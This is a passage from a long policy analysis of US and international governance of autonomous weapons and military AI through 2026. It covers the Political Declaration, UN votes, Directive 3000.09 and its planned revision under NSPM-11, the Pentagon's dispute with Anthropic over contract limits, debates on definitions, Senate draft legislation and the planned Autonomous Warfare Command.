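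The United States opposed a binding agreement long before it launched the Declaration. It held that existing law governs these weapons and that states mainly need guidance on how to apply it. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct. In May 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles that set out what existing law requires, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants and avoiding disproportionate harm. The experts did not adopt these articles or any rival proposal, and agreed only on four sets of non-binding conclusions.

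The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and one of its committees has voted every year since 2023 on a resolution about autonomous weapons. In 2023, five countries voted against it, including Russia and India, and eight abstained, including China and Israel. The United States was in neither group, according to Computer Weekly. The committee approved the 2024 resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In 2026, Stop Killer Robots reported 163 states in favour.

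American diplomats had become more openly opposed to UN work on military AI by then. On 6 November 2025 the United States and Russia voted against two other resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on AI and nuclear weapons (Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

In September 2026 the Geneva talks produced a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which nearly 130 countries accepted, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Washington Post then reported that American and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of important safeguards (IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026)). A fuller summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), describes a closed meeting on the last day, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners excluded. The two countries brought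 about ten lawyers each, and small delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

The deleted passages would have required weapons to behave predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and people to review AI-selected targets before an attack. The reliability requirement is nearly the same as the Pentagon's own principle, and the Declaration calls for rigorous testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness". Requiring a person to review every target, however, would have gone further than American policy, because the 2023 directive lets some weapons select their own targets after an informed commander has authorised their use.

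The convention's review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do next. Seven countries proposed negotiating a new set of rules, and about 100 wanted the result to be legally binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

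Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the final night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up on a "protocol", which would have been binding, and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock the text still said that states would "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone.

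Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and in his headline he blames both the United States and Russia. His account supports a narrower charge against the United States. American diplomats helped weaken the text earlier in the week, but the final refusals he describes were Russian. It is impossible to know whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock version if Russia had.

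### Human control of nuclear weapons

The sentence missing from the November Declaration had said that states should "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had already promised to keep a human in the loop for such actions in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy. The United States, Britain and France made the same commitment that July in a joint paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

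Steene and Jenks do not mention the omission in their commentary. The United States probably had not changed its mind about the principle, since President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. One guess is that the sentence was awkward in a document meant for dozens of countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

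The understanding with Xi secured China's agreement on this point, which the Declaration never did, but it was much narrower than the 2022 commitments. A promise that a person will take the final decision does not rule out using AI in the warning systems and analysis that inform it. The commitment with Britain and France covers those steps too, since it applies to actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out.

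The later record is more ambiguous. A 2025 UN resolution proposed by Mexico and others called for human oversight and control of the systems that govern nuclear weapons. According to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, the committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with the United States and other nuclear-armed states against. This vote did not cancel the earlier commitments, since a government can believe in human control and still not want the UN to supervise how it organises its nuclear forces. But a president can change those commitments because they are statements of policy, which is a reason to consider the Senate's proposed legal prohibition.

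### A declaration or a treaty

Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. Defenders could reply that governments can agree on good practice now, while a treaty that includes the main military powers may never come.

There is little evidence that the Declaration drew support away from a treaty. The United States had already opposed one for years. Endorsers also promise to pursue the measures "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere, and some have backed those other efforts too. Austria agreed to chair one of the Declaration's working groups and put forward the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in the same year. Austria and Ireland, another endorser, were among the seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks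 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The complaint that the text is vague is more convincing. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend this by arguing that testing should be more rigorous when failure would have worse consequences, which is sensible for a document that covers both payroll software and missiles. But the wording leaves each government to judge its own compliance. The Pentagon directive's phrase about human judgment has the same weakness. Unlike the Declaration, the directive partly makes up for this with a checklist and a requirement that three officials approve the weapon.

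The declaration gathered 54 endorsers in 13 months, faster than anything in Geneva, which gives some support to the view that shared practice is achievable. But the number does not show that any of those countries changed how it tests or approves weapons, and many had already accepted similar principles through NATO. The non-binding form was not enough to attract China, which had endorsed the vaguer call to action at the same summit. It also made it easy for the United States to lose interest, since Washington broke no obligation when it declined to endorse the document in A Coruña.

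Governments can negotiate a treaty outside the UN convention, where Russia has a veto, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons should now do the same. With about 100 countries in favour, they could probably produce a treaty. It would bind the countries that joined and could include the definitions and inspections that the Declaration lacks. However, the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, so it would not directly restrain some of the countries most likely to build and use these weapons.

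## What happened to the office and its rules after 2024

The merged office survived for at least a year after Horowitz left. In October 2025 the U.S. Department of War still listed Force Development and Emerging Capabilities among the policy staff's offices, with Jason Hamm as acting head. By mid-2026 Strategy and Force Development had replaced it on the list, under Christopher Bassler, who had been running a separate strategy office. It looks as though the Pentagon combined the force planners with the strategists. No office on the newer list has AI or "emerging capabilities" in its title.

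It is harder to tell what became of the AI work. Bassler's office advises on strategy, studies long-term trends, writes planning scenarios and talks to foreign counterparts, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Strategy and Force Development*. The page mentions technology only as one of several outside trends and does not mention weapon reviews. That omission proves little, because the merged office's page, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, did not mention them either.

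No available source identifies who now receives requests for senior review. The 2023 directive routes them to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, a post that no longer exists. A request would presumably still reach someone on the staff of the under secretary for policy.

Congress has meanwhile assigned some AI policy to more senior officials. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials, the AI Futures Steering Committee, to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence.

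### New orders on military AI

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024, two months after Horowitz left the Pentagon. The memorandum directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, and a companion framework barred some uses, such as removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. It is unclear what part, if any, the merged office played in the memorandum.

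The Trump administration changed the terms for companies first. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Vendors could then no longer add their own limits by contract, so the only remaining limits would be the law and the Pentagon's own policy. Liang thought the order implied that the Pentagon would reassess that policy too.

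It did so five months later, on 5 June, when President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden years. Commanders remain personally accountable under it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

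NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required it to review the directive every year after that. The department normally allows ten years between reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that can be described with confidence.

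A Pentagon official's comment in June suggests that the old confusion continued after the 2023 rewrite. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. The official may have meant only that a person authorises each weapon's use, which is much less than most readers would take the phrase to mean.

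On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, sent Hegseth six questions about the update. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on a computer's targeting recommendation, and how the Pentagon was weighing speed against the risk of an enemy manipulating a weapon to hit the wrong people. He also asked about safeguards for civilians in countries that host American forces, whether the Pentagon had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and which staff worked on civilian harm.

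Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that adversaries might use such incidents to undermine American access to bases and airspace. His case is therefore military as well as humanitarian, since an adversary could provoke an accident involving a hastily fielded weapon, and the host government might then restrict American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter, before the deadline.

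Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that his staff had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy. His case for "responsible speed" also assumed that they would, and a 90-day rewrite aimed at faster deployment would be a harder test of that assumption.

### What "fully autonomous" means

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the new contract terms. Its existing safeguards barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States, and the Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

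The argument was partly about terminology, as Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former adviser in the merged office, discuss in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's term is "autonomous weapon systems", and the directive has no separate class of fully autonomous ones. If the two terms mean the same thing, Anthropic's restriction would cover even the Navy's Phalanx gun in its automatic mode. If "fully autonomous" means a machine that decides on its own whom to kill and when, the restriction would cover very little that the Pentagon says it wants.

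Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that large language models such as Claude would be much use inside a weapon at present. The computer on board a drone needs narrow software with clear limits, and a general-purpose model would greatly expand the testing needed to prove the weapon works. If they are right, the clause on weapons had little immediate effect on what the Pentagon could put on a drone, though it could have mattered later.

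Horowitz and Kahn mainly argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, so they would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. Weapons differ in how much discretion they have in selecting and engaging targets, and that depends on human choices as well as technology, though people want a yes-or-no answer based on some obvious technical feature. They point out that weapons have had some autonomy for a very long time. In 1916 an inventor built an "electric dog" that followed light and promised that the same method would guide torpedoes, and during the Vietnam War American bombs steered themselves onto bridges.

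This describes weapons well but is less useful as a rule. A programme manager needs a yes-or-no answer on whether a weapon requires senior review, and the directive that Horowitz rewrote depends on such a cut-off. Thinking in degrees could still help officials decide how much evidence to demand once a weapon is under review.

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026), Noah Tan argues for keeping the directive's categories but making their boundaries clearer. He agrees with Horowitz and Kahn that hardware alone does not determine a weapon's category. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. In that case, only the drone's design settings and operating procedure make it semi-autonomous.

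Tan's best example concerns the "specific target group", the term that lets a semi-autonomous weapon choose among several targets. In it, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. The operator did select those tanks, but if the drones cannot tell them from other tanks of the same model, they are in effect attacking a type of target, which the glossary excludes. This could easily happen in battle, and the answer would determine whether the swarm needed senior review, so Tan has a strong case for clarifying the text.

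Software that picks targets but is not part of any weapon raises a larger problem. Horowitz and Kahn divide a military operation into three stages: deciding to start it, choosing targets, and using weapons against them. AI programs that recommend targets belong to the second stage. Horowitz and Kahn do not consider these programs weapon systems, because people decide whether to proceed and then pass the targets to those who operate the weapons.

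Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande disagree in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They want the directive's definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands a group of drones. They argue that this follows from the existing definition, which depends on what a human does and not on what the system is made of. Their example of where the technology is heading is Ukraine's Delta, a program that combines drone video, satellite images and other reports and helps units coordinate. They think such software will eventually be able to assign targets and weapons by itself, so a rule that applies only to the drone would not cover the software making the decision.

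The two positions differ less than they appear to. Both definitions would exclude software that only recommends targets, and the current text would probably treat software that can order a strike with no further human decision as part of an autonomous weapon. The hard cases are in between, where a person formally approves a long list of recommendations but has little time to check them. According to NOTUS, early in the 2026 war with Iran the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The reported error was in choosing the target, whatever part AI played, so stricter rules on the weapon that hit the school would not have prevented it.

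### The attempt to put the review into law

On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence authorisation act that would make the senior review a legal requirement. The Pentagon could not then remove the requirement by rewriting its own directive. Most of the text on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

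The draft is more detailed than the directive on some points. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to choose targets. The Pentagon would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and report incidents to Congress. The reports would address part of the secrecy problem, since legislators would at least learn when something had gone wrong.

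The draft does not settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Liang describes the new requirements as an elaboration of the phrase, while NOTUS reports that the bill does not spell out what the judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill lists features that a machine must have but does not specify how much a person must know or decide before an attack. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, would be responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions.

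The committee would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of nuclear weapons. Unlike the earlier policy commitments, the prohibition would bind later presidents. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

The House Armed Services Committee's version is shorter. It tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves most of the details to the department. Horowitz might prefer something between the two. He told NOTUS in June that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. In October he and Kahn complained that the Senate draft contained dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation".

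The committee then sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Democrats blocked it in mid-July because they opposed the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, under a rule that attached it to a disputed bill on voter identification.

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a bill. A month later, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still used the Senate bill's original number. There is no clear sign that either version had become law by early December 2026.

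Separate legislation, the text of which is in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver of the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. If it is in force, those committees can count the waivers, although the public still cannot.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

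Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been reorganising how it buys and uses drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had a budget of $225 million, replaced Replicator in late 2025, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, according to Bondar and Mande. In mid-2026 Hegseth also created a post to manage all unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*).

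On 30 September Hegseth announced a much bigger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands, such as Central Command, are the headquarters that run operations in a region or of a particular kind. Hegseth wants a four-star officer to lead the new command and wants it to have "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). These would let it do some of what the Army or Navy does, such as buying equipment, as well as take part in operations. Special Operations Command already has similar powers.

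*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that the command would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, and that each service would set up its own component. Its approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers. The command's name is a little misleading, because many unmanned systems have a remote pilot and are not autonomous weapons under the directive. Hegseth also announced new military specialties and career paths for people who operate robots. By Horowitz's own theory, changes like these are better evidence of adoption than another budget increase, provided the services carry them out.

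The exact powers of the Autonomous Warfare Command are still undecided. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November gives the planning team until the end of the year to discuss them with Congress and until 7 January 2027 to send Trump a nominee for commander. The command should have a first working capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation, but under the memo Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without it. In June, the Senate committee had proposed its own robotics command, which would have trained forces, written doctrine, and used its weapons in operations through the other combatant commands.

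The public plans do not cover how the command would fit into the senior review. A new command with its own power to buy weapons could become the largest source of requests for review, so an updated directive would need to specify whether the command must start reviews as the services do and where to send its requests.
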